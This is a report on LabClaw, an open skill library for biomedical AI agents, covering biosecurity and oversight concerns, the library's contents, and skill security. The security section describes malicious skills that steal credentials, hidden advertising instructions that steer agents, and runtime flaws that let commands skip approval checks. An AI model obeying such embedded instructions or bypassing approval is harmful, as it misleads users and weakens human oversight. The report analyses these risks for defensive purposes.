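# LabClaw and the concerns over automated biology

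## Avvenire's warning and the terms needed to judge it

LabClaw is a free library of written instructions for AI systems that do biomedical research. Researchers at Stanford and Princeton released it in March 2026. That month, *Avvenire*, the Italian Catholic daily, described LabClaw as a system that carries out complex research autonomously, and raised concerns about automated biology.

"Automated biology" is a loose name for biological research in which software or machines do work that scientists used to do themselves. At the drug company Recursion, for example, robots move plates of 1,536 tiny wells between incubators and microscopes and can run up to 2.2 million experiments a week, according to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* (July 2026). More recently, AI models have begun to help choose which experiment to run next.

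A library of instructions can't carry out research on its own. An AI model has to read the instructions, and a program has to run the model. If the research involves living material, a person or a robot also has to handle that material. So whether it is fair to say that LabClaw "carries out complex research autonomously" depends on what each of these parts does.

### The parts of an automated laboratory

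A simple chatbot answers a question and stops. An **agent** is an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps by calling tools, running code and acting on the results. An agent asked whether tomato plants flower earlier in warm years might download weather records, write a program to match them with flowering dates, fix an error caused by different date formats, rerun the program and draw a chart. Agents can also work in groups. In the Virtual Lab, a research platform described in Biohub's *With no need for sleep or food, AI-built ‘scientists’ get the job*, a "Principal Investigator" agent assembles other agents to act as the specialists on a research team. A human researcher proposes the question and monitors their meetings. The team designed and built a working computational method for an antibody-design problem in a few days.

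A **skill** is a text file, usually named SKILL.md, that sets out when and how an agent should use a tool and what output it should produce. A skill for bar charts might contain four lines: use this to compare amounts across groups, call this plotting package, label both axes, save the result as a PDF. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, developed the format and released it as an open standard. According to the standard's website, Agent Skills, the full instructions load only when a task calls for them, so an agent can have many skills available without filling the limited amount of text it can work with at once. The agent then follows the instructions, running any bundled code or opening other files as needed.

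The **runtime** is the program that runs an agent and gives it access to files, tools and skills, so much of what the agent can do depends on it. Suppose a gardener asks an agent to chart how many seeds sprouted each week. If the runtime opens only the folder holding the seed spreadsheet, the agent can read nothing else, but if it opens the whole disk, the agent can also read the gardener's tax returns. LabClaw's makers wrote it for a runtime called OpenClaw. The project page tells users to send their OpenClaw agent a single message, and the agent then fetches and installs the entire library.

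Biologists also distinguish between dry-lab and wet-lab research. **Dry-lab** research is done on a computer, such as data analysis, literature review and molecular modelling. An example is comparing the published DNA sequences of apple varieties to see which are closely related. **Wet-lab** research uses physical samples, whether people or robots handle them. An example is growing baker's yeast in sugar water and measuring how cloudy the water gets. At a US workshop in April 2024, Sajith Wickramasekara of the laboratory-software company Benchling described a cycle linking the two, in which experiments yield data, the data train models, and the models suggest what to test next. The National Academies published the workshop's proceedings as *Artificial Intelligence and Automated Laboratories for Biotechnology* (2024).

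AI has moved into the dry lab faster than the wet lab. Teran (2026), in *AIxBio Horizon Scan*, found that agents which write and run code had matured in ways that lower the barriers to computational biology. *AIxBio Horizon Scan Winter 2025-2026* (2026), which the security nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) published in the month of Avvenire's article, reported that general-purpose language models could already write code for liquid-handling robots, which move measured amounts of fluid between containers. But these robots were not widespread, and even advanced laboratories typically needed a human operator to physically assist them.

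A **cloud laboratory**, a robotic wet lab that customers operate remotely by sending instructions, narrows that gap for those who can pay. A food scientist at a small college might order a comparison of the acidity of six fruit juices and receive the measurements the next day, without owning any instruments. D.J. Kleinbaum of Emerald Cloud Lab told the National Academies workshop that such facilities combine robots with human technicians, and that his company vets both its users and their experiments. Customers have to plan every step in advance because nobody can adjust an experiment once it has started. Kleinbaum saw this change of habit as a major limit on adoption. He placed the cloud labs of 2024 about midway between a traditional laboratory and one that AI orchestrates from end to end, because software controlled the equipment but people still designed the experiments.

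### Four separate concerns

People can worry about automated biology for largely unrelated reasons. This report sorts them into four groups, a working division that is not Avvenire's. Three match risks that Joe Buccina of the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, a US congressional commission, listed at the same workshop: AI could help someone develop a harmful organism or substance, its outputs could be inaccurate, and automation could open laboratories to cyberattack. The other is the loss of human oversight.

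**Deliberate misuse** occurs when someone who intends harm gets further with an agent or a remote laboratory than they could have alone. The need for training and manual skill has always limited what such a person can do in biology, and automation partly substitutes for both. Drew Endy, who studies bioengineering at Stanford, warned in an NPR story carried by Michigan Public (2026) that AI could let people with little or no scientific training run experiments. But wider access is also the benefit these tools offer. Kleinbaum presented cloud labs as a way for researchers to use equipment their own institutions could never afford, and Tessa Alexanian of the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science said it is difficult to keep access open for legitimate users while preventing misuse.

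Researchers in the field are also concerned about misuse. In *A call for built-in biosecurity safeguards for generative AI tools*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argued for building protections into the tools themselves. The signatories included staff of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and scientists at Princeton and Stanford, the two universities that LabClaw came from nine months later. The seriousness of the danger depends largely on what researchers call uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with AI than with ordinary resources such as internet search. A tool that only repeats what a search engine would have found provides little uplift, even if the subject is alarming.

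**Wrong results can be accepted as right** without anyone intending it. An agent may swap two columns in a spreadsheet and then write a fluent account of an effect that does not exist. It may also work correctly from bad data. Adrienne Hoarfrost of the University of Georgia told the National Academies workshop that only about 30 percent of the genes in a typical ocean sample have any description of what they do, and that the reference databases can be biased or inaccurate. An agent that looks up a gene in them will pass on any error in the entry. Charles Fracchia of BIO-ISAC, an organisation that shares security information across the biotechnology industry, called poor data integrity the biggest threat to the bioeconomy.

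Automation can also reduce errors, such as those a tired student might make when pipetting by hand. A cloud laboratory performs each experiment exactly as specified and documents it along the way, so another researcher can repeat the work quickly.

**Loss of human oversight** can occur even when a person remains formally in charge of research, if they no longer have a real chance to notice a problem or stop it. The volume of results alone might cause this, since no one reads two million results a week. Scientific American described how oversight works at night in the A-Lab, a robotic materials laboratory that the University of California, Berkeley, runs with Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. When a rack jams or a sample spills, the robots halt, and a sleeping graduate student gets an email and a Slack alert and can try to fix the fault from bed. This is inconvenient, but it brings a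 person back to look at the experiment.

Engineers are now removing some of those interruptions. Anthropic's *Previewing the Model Hardware Standard* (2026) introduced a shared specification that lets agents operate microscopes, liquid handlers and robotic arms, adjust an experiment while it runs and, in some cases, recover from hardware errors without human intervention. Anthropic first gave the standard to a limited group of partners, partly to build safety evaluations before making it open source. Automating recovery from a jammed rack is harmless in itself, but it is unclear which other decisions will be automated and whether anyone will review the record afterwards.

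**Insecure software.** An outsider may get in through the program that connects the scientist to the agent, even if the scientist means well and the agent is accurate. The Italian press had raised this problem with OpenClaw weeks before Avvenire wrote about LabClaw. L'Indipendente's *OpenClaw si sta diffondendo velocemente sollevando preoccupazioni* (2026), whose title means "OpenClaw is spreading fast and raising concerns", warned that the agents can access everything stored on a user's computer, including credit card numbers, unless the user sets aside a separate machine. Demand for separate machines reduced stocks of Mac Minis and other small computers. On a researcher's laptop, the exposed files could include unpublished results or patient records.

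Separating the four concerns is useful because a remedy for one often does nothing for another, and sometimes makes it worse. A more accurate agent produces fewer false findings, but that accuracy also makes it more useful to somebody with bad intentions. Makers of synthetic DNA may stop a dangerous purchase by checking customers' orders, but these checks will not catch a bad statistic. Running OpenClaw on a spare computer protects the user's bank card details without improving the quality of the science.

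### Four questions about autonomy

All four concerns become more pressing as a system does more without people, so the meaning of "autonomous" matters. The word is ambiguous, but we can clarify it by asking who set the goal, who planned the steps, who did the physical work, and who checked the result.

One routine experiment is to find the temperature at which baker's yeast grows fastest. A student can do all of it with a few flasks, an incubator and a device that measures cloudiness. The same experiment can be run in several other ways, and someone writing a press release could call most of them autonomous.

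| How the yeast experiment runs | Who set the goal | Who planned the steps | Who did the physical work | Who checked the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A student works alone at the bench | Student | Student | Student | Student |
| An agent writes the protocol and the student follows it | Student | Agent | Student | Student |
| The student sends a finished protocol to a cloud laboratory | Student | Student | Robots and technicians | Student |
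| An agent analyses yeast measurements that others have published | Student | Agent | Earlier researchers | Student, or nobody |
| An agent sends protocols to a cloud laboratory, reads the data and picks the next temperatures | Student | Agent | Robots and technicians | Agent, unless the student looks |

A person sets the goal in every row, but the other three columns vary independently. When an agent writes the protocol, the student still does everything by hand and may well notice that the flask smells wrong. LabOS, the laboratory system LabClaw was written for, works similarly, displaying guidance in smart glasses. With the cloud laboratory, the student has thought through every step but touches nothing. In the last row, the student may learn of a mistake only after the agent has run several more rounds based on it.

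Working laboratories vary in the same way. Shetty, a scientist in the NPR story that Michigan Public carried, used to rush through designing experiments because she still had all the pipetting to do. Robots now do the pipetting overnight, so she spends more of her time on design. The Virtual Lab automated the planning instead. Its agents worked out the method while the human researcher supplied the question and watched.

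The A-Lab's autonomy is harder to classify. Its robots do the physical work, except when a fault requires a person. Scientific American described an AI agent that interprets the results and proposes the next round of experiments, but also said that humans set the direction and decide what to test next. Both descriptions can be true if the agent proposes and people approve, in which case the lab's autonomy depends on how often people reject the agent's proposals. They cannot have much time to do so, because the lab goes through cycles of experiment at roughly 100 times the speed of a human researcher.

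The A-Lab's robots made samples quickly, but the laboratory ran into trouble over checking what they were. In 2023 its team reported in *Nature* that the laboratory had autonomously made dozens of new materials within days. Outside researchers, working at ordinary speed, then questioned whether the materials were really new and whether the data supported the claims, and the paper was later corrected.

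## LabClaw: what the library contains and does

LabClaw's makers describe it in the README, the introductory page of its code repository, as "a skill library, not a monolithic software package". Most of it is text, and it has no laboratory, robots or AI model. Users can install the whole collection or copy a single folder.

Yingcheng Wu, Jinglin Jian and Zhe Zhao put the collection together in Le Cong's research group at Stanford and Mengdi Wang's at Princeton. LabClaw's project site lists the chipmaker NVIDIA and the smart-glasses maker VITURE among the founding partners. The original is on the code-sharing site GitHub, under the account wu-yc, and other accounts hold copies. The MIT licence lets anyone use, change or sell the skills for any purpose, as long as they keep the copyright notice. *Owl-AuraID 1.0* (2026), a paper on AI systems that operate scientific instruments, cited the repository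 the same month it came out.

The library grew quickly and then seems to have stopped growing. The project site counted 206 skills. SourcePulse's *LabClaw*, a tracker's page from May 2026, listed 211, including five new ones for analysing video, and the README now lists 240. Many of the later additions are for the laboratory system LabOS, and a public registry of skills had already recorded several of them by 15 March. SourcePulse found in May that nobody had changed the repository for two months. Vibe Index's *wu-yc/labclaw* recorded 1,036 GitHub stars, which are roughly bookmarks, in July, barely up from 1,015 in May.

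An unrelated open-source project, which existed by February 2026, is also called LabClaw. It has its own website, labclaw.org, and a different licence. The shared name could easily mislead someone, because this project is much closer to what a reader of Avvenire might imagine. Its developers describe it as a platform that runs a cycle of observing, hypothesising, experimenting and validating, with a hardware layer that includes a safety checker. The Stanford and Princeton library has no built-in cycle or safety checker of this kind.

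### What the 240 skills cover

| Domain | Skills | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 86 | Comparing gene activity between samples, looking up proteins |
| General and data science | 54 | Choosing a statistical test, writing a manuscript |
| Pharmacy | 36 | Searching drug databases, predicting how a molecule binds to a protein |
| Literature | 33 | Finding papers and patents, managing citations |
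| Medicine | 22 | Matching patients to clinical trials, reading medical scans |
| Vision | 5 | Tracking a researcher's hands in video from smart glasses |
| Visualization | 4 | Drawing charts for publication |

Some skills overlap, so an agent can learn somewhat fewer different tasks than the total number of skills. Two skills search PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers, one directly and one through a commercial service. The drug databases ChEMBL and DrugBank are also covered by two skills each. Other skills have little to do with biology, such as those for drafting patents, designing posters and applying for grants.

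In their credit line, the makers accurately say that they "curated" the skills, since other groups wrote many of them. Of the 211 skills in the README's catalogue, 54 have names that begin with "tooluniverse". ToolUniverse is a large collection of scientific tools for AI agents, made by the Zitnik Lab at Harvard. The lab also publishes skills for using those tools, and its *AI Agent Skills* lists a general skill that directs an agent to 54 specialised ones. LabClaw probably took in the whole set as it stood at the time. One of these skills is for predicting whether two drugs will interact, and another is for grading the evidence found in a literature search.

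Researchers can connect an OpenClaw agent to ToolUniverse without LabClaw. According to the Kempner Institute's *Kempner Researchers Create Social Network for “AI Scientists” to Collaborate*, two members of the Harvard group did so for ClawInstitute, a platform on which agents propose research ideas, run computer experiments and review one another's work. So if LabClaw disappeared, a determined user could reassemble much of it from public sources. LabClaw's makers a‌dded the skills for LabOS and put everything in a single package.

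Another supplier is K-Dense, which maintains a larger scientific skill library and sells a hosted research service. LabClaw's README thanks K-Dense for its support. The opening of K-Dense's skill for analysing single cells, which appears in Tessl's *Scanpy*, matches the LabClaw version word for word. Several LabClaw skills also retain K-Dense's advertising, ending with an instruction that the agent should "proactively suggest" the company's paid platform when a user's request becomes complex. A biologist who installs LabClaw for its statistics may therefore get sales advice from an agent without knowing that the skills include this instruction.

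The Biomni skill is unusual because it gives the user's agent another agent to use, an autonomous biomedical agent called Biomni from a different Stanford laboratory. According to the skill's text, which Tessl's *Biomni* reproduces, the user's agent installs Biomni, downloads about 11 gigabytes of biomedical data and passes on a question in ordinary language. Biomni then breaks the question into steps, writes and runs code, and interprets the results. LabClaw's file only explains how to start Biomni, so how well Biomni does this is a separate matter from LabClaw.

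### What is in a skill file

The README lists four parts for every skill: an overview, situations in which to use it, key capabilities and worked examples. The file for LabClaw's *Voice Command to Skill* has all four. Its overview describes the skill's purpose, turning a researcher's spoken request into a call to another skill. The listed situations include a person wearing gloves who cannot type. The capabilities section has a table that matches common requests to skills. For example, it matches "any errors?" to a skill for spotting mistakes in laboratory video. The worked examples follow four requests from the spoken words to the reply.

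An agent reads a full file like this only when a task requires it. *Scientific Agent Skills* (Kassis, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a paper on K-Dense's own library of 163 skills, describes how the agent chooses which file to read. At startup, the runtime gives the model each skill's name and a short description. The model then opens the file whose description seems to fit the request, and opens further reference documents only if that file refers to them.

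This saves a lot of space. In the K-Dense library, all 163 descriptions take up about 7 percent of a limit of 200,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), while the full documentation is almost 15 times as long as the limit allows. If LabClaw's descriptions are about as long, its 240 skills take up roughly a tenth of the limit.

The disadvantage is that the agent has to choose a skill from a description of a few dozen words. Kassis and colleagues measured how much the descriptions in their own library overlap, and the most similar pair were for datamol and RDKit, two toolkits for working with molecules. LabClaw has skills for both. Some of LabClaw's descriptions include directions to help the agent choose. The one for anndata, a file format for single-cell data, sends it to a different skill for the analysis itself. Kassis and colleagues recommend installing only the skills a project needs,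 so that the model has fewer to confuse, but LabClaw's quick-start instruction installs them all.

Skills work in sequence when the output of one becomes the input of the next. In one example in the voice file, a researcher asks the agent to analyse a video and export the results to Excel. The agent opens the cell-analysis skill, saves the measurements to a file, then opens the export skill and gives it that file. The agent should offer to run the analysis first if there are no measurements to export, and ask for confirmation before overwriting an existing spreadsheet.

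None of this happens just because the file describes it. The voice skill refers to speech recognition, a memory of the current experiment and a live video feed, all of which other software has to provide. The model can also fail to follow the instructions. Kassis and colleagues note that an agent may leave out steps, change their order or continue past a point where it should have stopped.

### One analysis from data to report

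Suppose a student has downloaded a public dataset of blood cells from healthy volunteers. The data come from single-cell RNA sequencing, which counts the RNA copies of each gene in thousands of separate cells. The result is a huge table with a row for each cell and a column for each gene. The student asks an agent to identify the cell types, make a figure and write up the findings.

The agent would probably choose LabClaw's skill for Scanpy, a widely used free package for this kind of analysis. The skills.sh page *Scanpy* shows the full file. The first step is to load the table, and the file covers several common formats.

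The next step is quality control, because some rows in the table do not represent healthy single cells. The example in the skill keeps cells with at least 200 active genes and drops genes that appear in fewer than three cells. It also removes any cell in which 5 percent or more of the RNA comes from mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy. A high share often means that the cell was damaged. But heart muscle cells naturally contain a lot of mitochondrial RNA, so the same limit could remove healthy ones. According to the file, the typical range is 5 to 20 percent and the threshold should be adjusted to the dataset, so somebody has to look at the plots and decide.

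The agent then adjusts the counts so that cells with more RNA overall do not dominate, and picks out the 2,000 genes that vary most between cells. It uses these genes to draw a map on which similar cells lie close together and to divide the cells into clusters. One setting controls how finely it divides them. T cells, a type of immune cell, might form one cluster at a low value and four at a high value. The skill recommends trying several values, but the data do not determine which is right.

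To name each cluster, the agent looks for genes that are especially active in it. A cluster with high activity of the gene CD14 is probably made up of monocytes, a type of white blood cell. In the file's example, the names are typed in by hand, and the file includes advice to check each one against several genes. The agent can then save the labelled map as a print-quality PDF.

To write the report, the agent can open the scientific-writing skill, which requires full paragraphs instead of bullet points, and the citation skill, which covers finding accurate references. Another skill drafts a methods section from the record of what the agent did.

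The student could get all of this in one sitting without writing any code. But whether the report is right depends on decisions that are easy to miss in a finished figure. New York University's GenCore tutorial, *Single-cell RNA-seq analysis with Scanpy*, teaches people to set thresholds from their own data and to review possible doublets, which are pairs of cells that the machine has recorded as one. LabClaw's main Scanpy file has no step for doublets, so an agent that follows it closely could report a few of them as a new cell type.

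The file also contains small errors. For example, an early plotting command colours the map by cluster before the agent has made any clusters, so running the code from top to bottom would produce an error. A capable model would find and fix this within seconds.

An error that produces no message is more serious. Suppose the student moves on to a study with 100 cells from each of three treated mice and 100 from each of three untreated mice. Kassis and colleagues point out that each group has a sample size of three, not 300, because cells from the same mouse are not independent. Yet the Scanpy file's example for comparing treated and control samples runs its statistical test on individual cells. The program would run normally, but its results could look far more certain than data from six mice justify.

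The current K-Dense library includes a skill on experimental design that warns against this mistake. LabClaw's catalogue has no skill of that name. K-Dense publishes almost ten releases a month, but a LabClaw user gets a correction only if somebody copies it into LabClaw. A good model might apply the rule anyway from its general training, but the student would still need to know enough to check.

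### Skills that reach laboratory equipment

A small part of the library deals with physical experiments. LabClaw's *PyLabRobot* (2026) covers a free programming toolkit that can operate liquid-handling robots, incubators, centrifuges and other machines from different manufacturers. Another skill is specific to Opentrons, a maker of pipetting robots. The Adaptyv skill is for a cloud laboratory that tests proteins. An agent that has designed a protein on a computer can use this skill to have the protein measured without anyone in its own laboratory handling a sample.

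LabClaw's most direct link between text and machines is the skill *Robot Protocol Step Generator* (2026). With it, an agent can turn a written procedure, such as a laboratory's own instructions or the methods section of a published paper, into code for a robot, working out the volumes, containers and timings. The file lists running the code in a simulator first as one way to use the skill, but this step is optional, and nothing in a text file could force an agent to take it.

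Other skills are written for experiments in which a person does the bench work. LabClaw's *realtime_protocol_guidance_prompts* (2026) is for instructing a researcher during an experiment, and it limits instructions to 15 words when spoken or eight when shown on smart glasses. LabClaw's *protocol_video_matching* (2026) is for comparing video of an experiment with the written procedure. The person in the video may be a trainee whose supervisor is watching from elsewhere, though the file also covers checking a robot arm.

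An agent with a skill for a robot can use the robot only if somebody owns it, connects it, loads it with plates and pipette tips, and gives the agent access. The skill's instructions may also be incomplete. An automated review by Tessl, which runs a registry of skills, found that LabClaw's PyLabRobot file refers to six missing files. An agent that needed one of them would have to look elsewhere or guess.

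Some early press coverage described this part of the library as if it were the whole. On 12 March, *Stanford-Princeton Team Open-Sources LabClaw* (Smith, 2026) presented LabClaw as a layer that translates ordinary language into robot actions. In its account, a scientist would ask for a sample to be prepared, and LabClaw would break the request down, validate it and turn it into precise steps for the hardware. The article cites posts on the social network X as its source, and the website labels it as AI-generated.

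That description is reasonable for what an agent might do with the Robot Protocol Step Generator, apart from the validation, but it does not fit the skills for searching papers, choosing statistical tests or drawing charts, which make up far more of the collection. Smith also wrote that LabClaw makes sure skills are combined correctly and executed reliably, but the library has no program that does this. If an agent combines two skills badly, the only safeguards are the model, the runtime and whoever is watching.

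Other outlets described LabClaw more accurately. Aigazine called it a modular skill library that agents can install, call and chain together. SuanNi's *How LabClaw, LabOS, and MedOS Are Turning AI into a Collaborative Scientist* compared the skills to building blocks that researchers assemble into workflows.

### Does it carry out complex research autonomously?

Avvenire's description had some basis. LabClaw's makers invite users on the project site to deploy it as a "persistent autonomous agent that never sleeps", which would watch instruments and respond to problems "without human intervention". But this passage describes what a user might build with the library. The README comes even closer to the newspaper's wording when it describes Biomni as an autonomous framework for "executing complex research tasks", but Biomni is a separate agent that LabClaw users can install.

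In the blood-cell example, LabClaw supplied the order of the steps, the starting thresholds and the sample code. The model interpreted the request, chose the skills, adapted the code and wrote the report. OpenClaw, the runtime, let the model open files and run programs. The student posed the question and found the data. Other people had drawn the blood and sequenced the cells long before.

These contributions are not equally important. A strong model could probably do most of the analysis without LabClaw, because Scanpy is popular and has extensive public documentation. Kassis and colleagues acknowledge that, for skill libraries in general, adding a skill produces no measurable improvement if the model can already complete the task. Skills are more likely to matter for unfamiliar instruments or for the unwritten conventions of a field.

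An agent with LabClaw can also take over some of the student's role. The library has skills for generating hypotheses, so the agent could suggest the question as well as answer it. It also has a skill for peer review, which the agent could use to criticise its own report. That might catch a missing citation, but it is less likely to catch a wrong assumption, since the same model would be making the assumption and reviewing it.

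So Avvenire's phrase can be fair for a complete system doing research on a computer, because an agent equipped with LabClaw can plan and finish a long analysis without help between the request and the report. The phrase is wrong for LabClaw by itself, and it goes too far for experiments with physical samples. For those, the library provides instructions and code, but people still have to supply and prepare the equipment or pay a cloud laboratory to do the work.

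### Tests and safety rules

The makers call all 240 skills "production-ready", but neither the README nor the project site reports a test of whether agents do better research with them. SourcePulse also noted that the README lacks performance benchmarks.

Outsiders have tested a few of the skills. By December 2026, Tessl's page *github.com/wu-yc/LabClaw* showed test results for only two of the first twenty skills in its alphabetical list. Agents averaged 95 percent with the skill for Biopython, a package for handling biological sequences, and 94 percent with the one for Benchling, a laboratory record-keeping system. Tessl says the skills raised scores by about a third. However, each figure comes from three scenarios, and both skills cover well-documented software.

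Kassis and colleagues, who built a similar library of 163 skills, did not test whether it improves scientific work, and they say that skills do not replace expert review. They cite a study in which the benefit of skills fell towards zero when agents had to find the right one in a large, uncurated collection. In an earlier evaluation by four of the five authors, agents answering real scientific requests were better at communicating than at being accurate, and their most common fault was claiming too much. A well-written report on blood cells is therefore weak evidence that the analysis behind it is sound.

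Few people may be relying on LabClaw. The skills.sh registry page *wu-yc/labclaw* recorded about 2,900 installations across 208 skills, with between 13 and 18 for each skill. Most likely, about 13 users installed the whole library and a few others installed single skills. However, people who installed it by messaging OpenClaw would probably not appear in these figures, so the true number of users could be much higher.

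The README and the project site also contain no safety policy, and do not say who should use the library, which kinds of research are off limits or how to report a dangerous skill. The makers may have seen no need for a policy because most of the skills explain how to use public software and databases. Some individual files include precautions, such as the confirmation before overwriting a spreadsheet. The strongest warning is in the Biomni skill, which states that Biomni runs AI-written code "with full system privileges". It advises users to run Biomni in an isolated environment, keep passwords and other credentials away from it, and review the code before running it in sensitive settings.

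## The security of LabClaw's skills as installed software

The Biomni skill's warning about full system privileges applies in a milder form to the whole library. An agent follows a skill's instructions with the permissions of the person running the agent. If a biologist can delete a folder or email a collaborator from a laptop, the biologist's agent usually can too. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) say in *Do Not Mention This to the User* that installing a skill typically gives it the user's full privileges on the computer, with little scrutiny or confirmation.

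Antivirus programs mostly look for harmful code, but a skill can cause trouble without containing any. Koc, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *ClawHub Security Signals*, examined 67,453 skills from ClawHub, OpenClaw's public marketplace, and found code files in only about 10 percent of them. They attribute much of the risk to what the text leads a capable agent to do. A skill can also bring in other software. LabClaw's Benchling skill, for example, starts by installing Benchling's programming kit. According to *skills registry threat models* (2026), installing one skill can trigger several software installers because of a file the user never read.

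LabClaw's quick-start message installs the whole library without the user having to look at any of the files first. The message doesn't specify a version, so the agent fetches whatever the repository contains that day.

### What a laboratory's agent can reach

Tessl's *benchling-integration* reproduces the skill for Benchling, the laboratory record-keeping system. With it, an agent can read and edit DNA and protein sequences, record that a tube has moved to another freezer box, write notebook entries, update the status of tasks and search the laboratory's past data. The agent has the same permissions as the user whose access key it uses. Anthropic's connection to Benchling is similarly broad. According to Anthropic's *Using the Benchling Extension in Claude*, Claude can search a customer's entire Benchling environment, within the user's existing permissions.

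A leak from such an account could expose years of unpublished work. An unwanted change might be harder to notice. If an agent records a tube in the wrong box, a colleague could thaw the wrong sample months later. One code example in the Benchling skill marks each pending task complete if it passes an automatic check, but the user has to write that check.

Other LabClaw skills connect agents to LabArchives notebooks, collections of microscope images, cloud services for genomic data, and pipetting robots. Few laboratories will connect all of these, but one agent could hold credentials for several.

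### Automated scans of LabClaw

Tessl's registry shows a security rating for most of the LabClaw skills it lists. Tessl credits the scans to Snyk, which sells software security tools. On 3 December 2026, Tessl's LabClaw page showed the first 20 skills in alphabetical order.

| Rating | Number | Skills |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 1 | aeon |
| High | 4 | arxiv-search, benchling-integration, biorxiv-search, clinical-trials-search |
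| Low | 4 | biorxiv-database, brenda-database, chembl-database, clinvar-database |
| Passed | 9 | alphafold-database, anndata, arboreto, article-writing, biomni, biopython, bioservices, cellxgene-census, clinpgx-database |
| No rating | 2 | analyze_lab_video_cell_behavior, clinical-reports |

Half of the 18 rated skills passed. But the list covers only 20 skills, a twelfth of the library, and it is alphabetical rather than a random sample. For instance, it contains none of the ToolUniverse skills, whose names begin with T. Two skills from later in the alphabet have their own pages. Snyk rated medrxiv-search "high" and, according to Tessl's *opentrons-integration*, rated the skill for Opentrons pipetting robots "critical".

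Most of the high ratings concern access keys, which work much like passwords. The literature-search skills use a commercial service called Valyu, which identifies each customer by such a key. On Tessl's page for *arxiv-search*, Snyk objects that the agent has to ask for the key and then write it into a command. The key therefore stays in the record of the conversation, where someone else might find it. Snyk gives the same reason on Tessl's pages for *biorxiv-search* and *medrxiv-search*. The clinical-trials skill also uses Valyu, so its high rating probably has the same cause.

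All three pages also list a low-severity finding that the agent reads text written by strangers and might mistake some of it for an instruction. This risk is hard to avoid in a tool for reading scientific papers.

The Benchling skill's rating depends on the scanner. Snyk's *benchling-integration* (2026), an audit of a copy in another collection, flagged sample code with a space for the key in the code itself. An agent might follow the example using a real key. Elsewhere, the same file advises users to keep keys out of their code. Gen Agent Trust Hub's *benchling-integration* (2026), an automated audit, cited that advice and passed LabClaw's copy as safe.

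Gen's results for the search skills are also hard to reconcile. On the same day in March, Gen Agent Trust Hub passed arxiv-search but gave a medium warning to medrxiv-search, which handles the key in almost the same way (Gen Agent Trust Hub, *medrxiv-search*, 2026). The warning was that other users of the computer might be able to see the key, which matters on a shared laboratory workstation. Gen also passed LabClaw's PyLabRobot skill because its commands for drawing up liquid and setting temperatures suit its stated purpose. But a temperature that suits one experiment can ruin another, and scanning the file doesn't show which samples are in the machine.

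The reason for the two critical ratings is less clear. Snyk's *opentrons-integration* (2026) covers another collection's copy of the robot skill. Its critical finding was K-Dense's advertising, which Snyk treated as a hidden attempt to change the agent's behaviour. LabClaw's critical ratings may have the same cause. However, Tessl's page for the Biomni skill includes the same advertisement, and that skill passed with no findings, even though it also contains a warning about system privileges.

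A rating therefore shows only whether the scanner found a pattern that somebody should review, not whether the skill's author meant harm or anyone has been harmed. Liu and colleagues' first scan of skills in two registries other than ClawHub flagged 4,287. They ran them all in isolation with fake passwords as bait, then examined the 762 that did something suspicious. They confirmed 157 as malicious, fewer than 4 percent of those first flagged.

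Tessl and Snyk also have a commercial interest in these ratings. Tessl places an offer to "fix and improve this skill with Tessl" next to its findings on arxiv-search. But anyone can confirm the problem with the access keys by reading the file.

LabClaw's makers probably inherited that problem. Snyk flagged arxiv-search in another collection on 15 February 2026, before LabClaw came out, and flagged LabClaw's copy on 15 March. The high rating was still there in December. The makers have apparently not replied publicly to any of the scans. The fix could be small, such as having users enter the key themselves, outside the conversation.

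### Malicious skills and OpenClaw's response

Some people have published harmful skills for OpenClaw on purpose. Underhill (2026), in *Hundreds of Malicious Skills Found in OpenClaw’s ClawHub*, reported that the security company Koi had checked 2,857 ClawHub skills and found 341 malicious ones, or about one in eight. Koi's count rose to 824 as the marketplace grew. Many of these skills were built to steal passwords and other credentials.

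A few attackers may be responsible for most of the malicious skills. *MalSkillBench* (2026) analysed 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and found that 86 percent used the same trick, which it attributes to a few large campaigns. Liu and colleagues traced more than half of their 157 cases to a single source. The registries removed them all after the researchers reported them.

Carelessly written skills were a separate problem. In February 2026, Snyk scanned all 3,984 skills then on ClawHub and found that 283 of them, about 7 percent, exposed credentials. Snyk stressed that these were working, popular skills and "not active malware". LabClaw's literature-search skills seem to belong in this group. Nobody appears to have reported a malicious skill in LabClaw.

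That month, OpenClaw announced that VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, would check every skill published on ClawHub. VirusTotal compares the files with known malware, and a language model analyses what the skill does. ClawHub approves skills judged benign, puts a warning on suspicious ones and blocks downloads of malicious ones. The Hacker News' *Malicious ClawHub Skills* (2026) noted that active skills are also rescanned daily, in case a clean one becomes malicious. OpenClaw appointed a lead security adviser and promised a formal process for reporting problems. It also cautioned that the scans were "not a silver bullet", because a harmful instruction in ordinary language would not match any virus signature.

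By the end of May, ClawHub was using three scanners, with an AI model making the final classification. Koc and colleagues, who work for the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, reported that this system labeled 62 percent of skills clean, 38 percent suspicious and 0.3 percent malicious. They caution that people have not checked these labels, so the figures are a poor guide to how common malicious skills are.

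The three scanners seldom agreed, mainly because they examine different things. Of the skills that were flagged, 82 percent were flagged by only one scanner. VirusTotal, which concentrates on bundled files, flagged 73 percent of the skills that had a malicious verdict. NVIDIA's SkillSpector, which examines a skill's instructions and the powers it requests, flagged only 7 percent of them. But SkillSpector flagged three-quarters of the skills with a suspicious verdict, most of which VirusTotal had passed.

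Many skills that a scanner flags as risky are legitimate. One skill for retrieving a user's health data received a SkillSpector risk score of 100 and a clean verdict, because it handles sensitive information but does so openly. A skill that connects an agent to a laboratory's notebooks could reasonably receive the same score and verdict.

ClawHub's checks may not help someone who installs LabClaw with the quick-start message, because the agent then fetches the files from GitHub. OpenClaw's own safeguards have also had faults. GitLab's *CVE-2026-53845* (2026), a security notice from June, reported that some skill commands could run without the usual checks. In July, GitLab's *GHSA-cqwv-9qjx-vxw2* (2026) reported that an agent could apply a change that was still awaiting approval. Both faults affected only particular features and versions. Both notices add that OpenClaw trusts installed plugins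 unless a separate barrier, such as a sandbox, is in place.

### Protections and their costs

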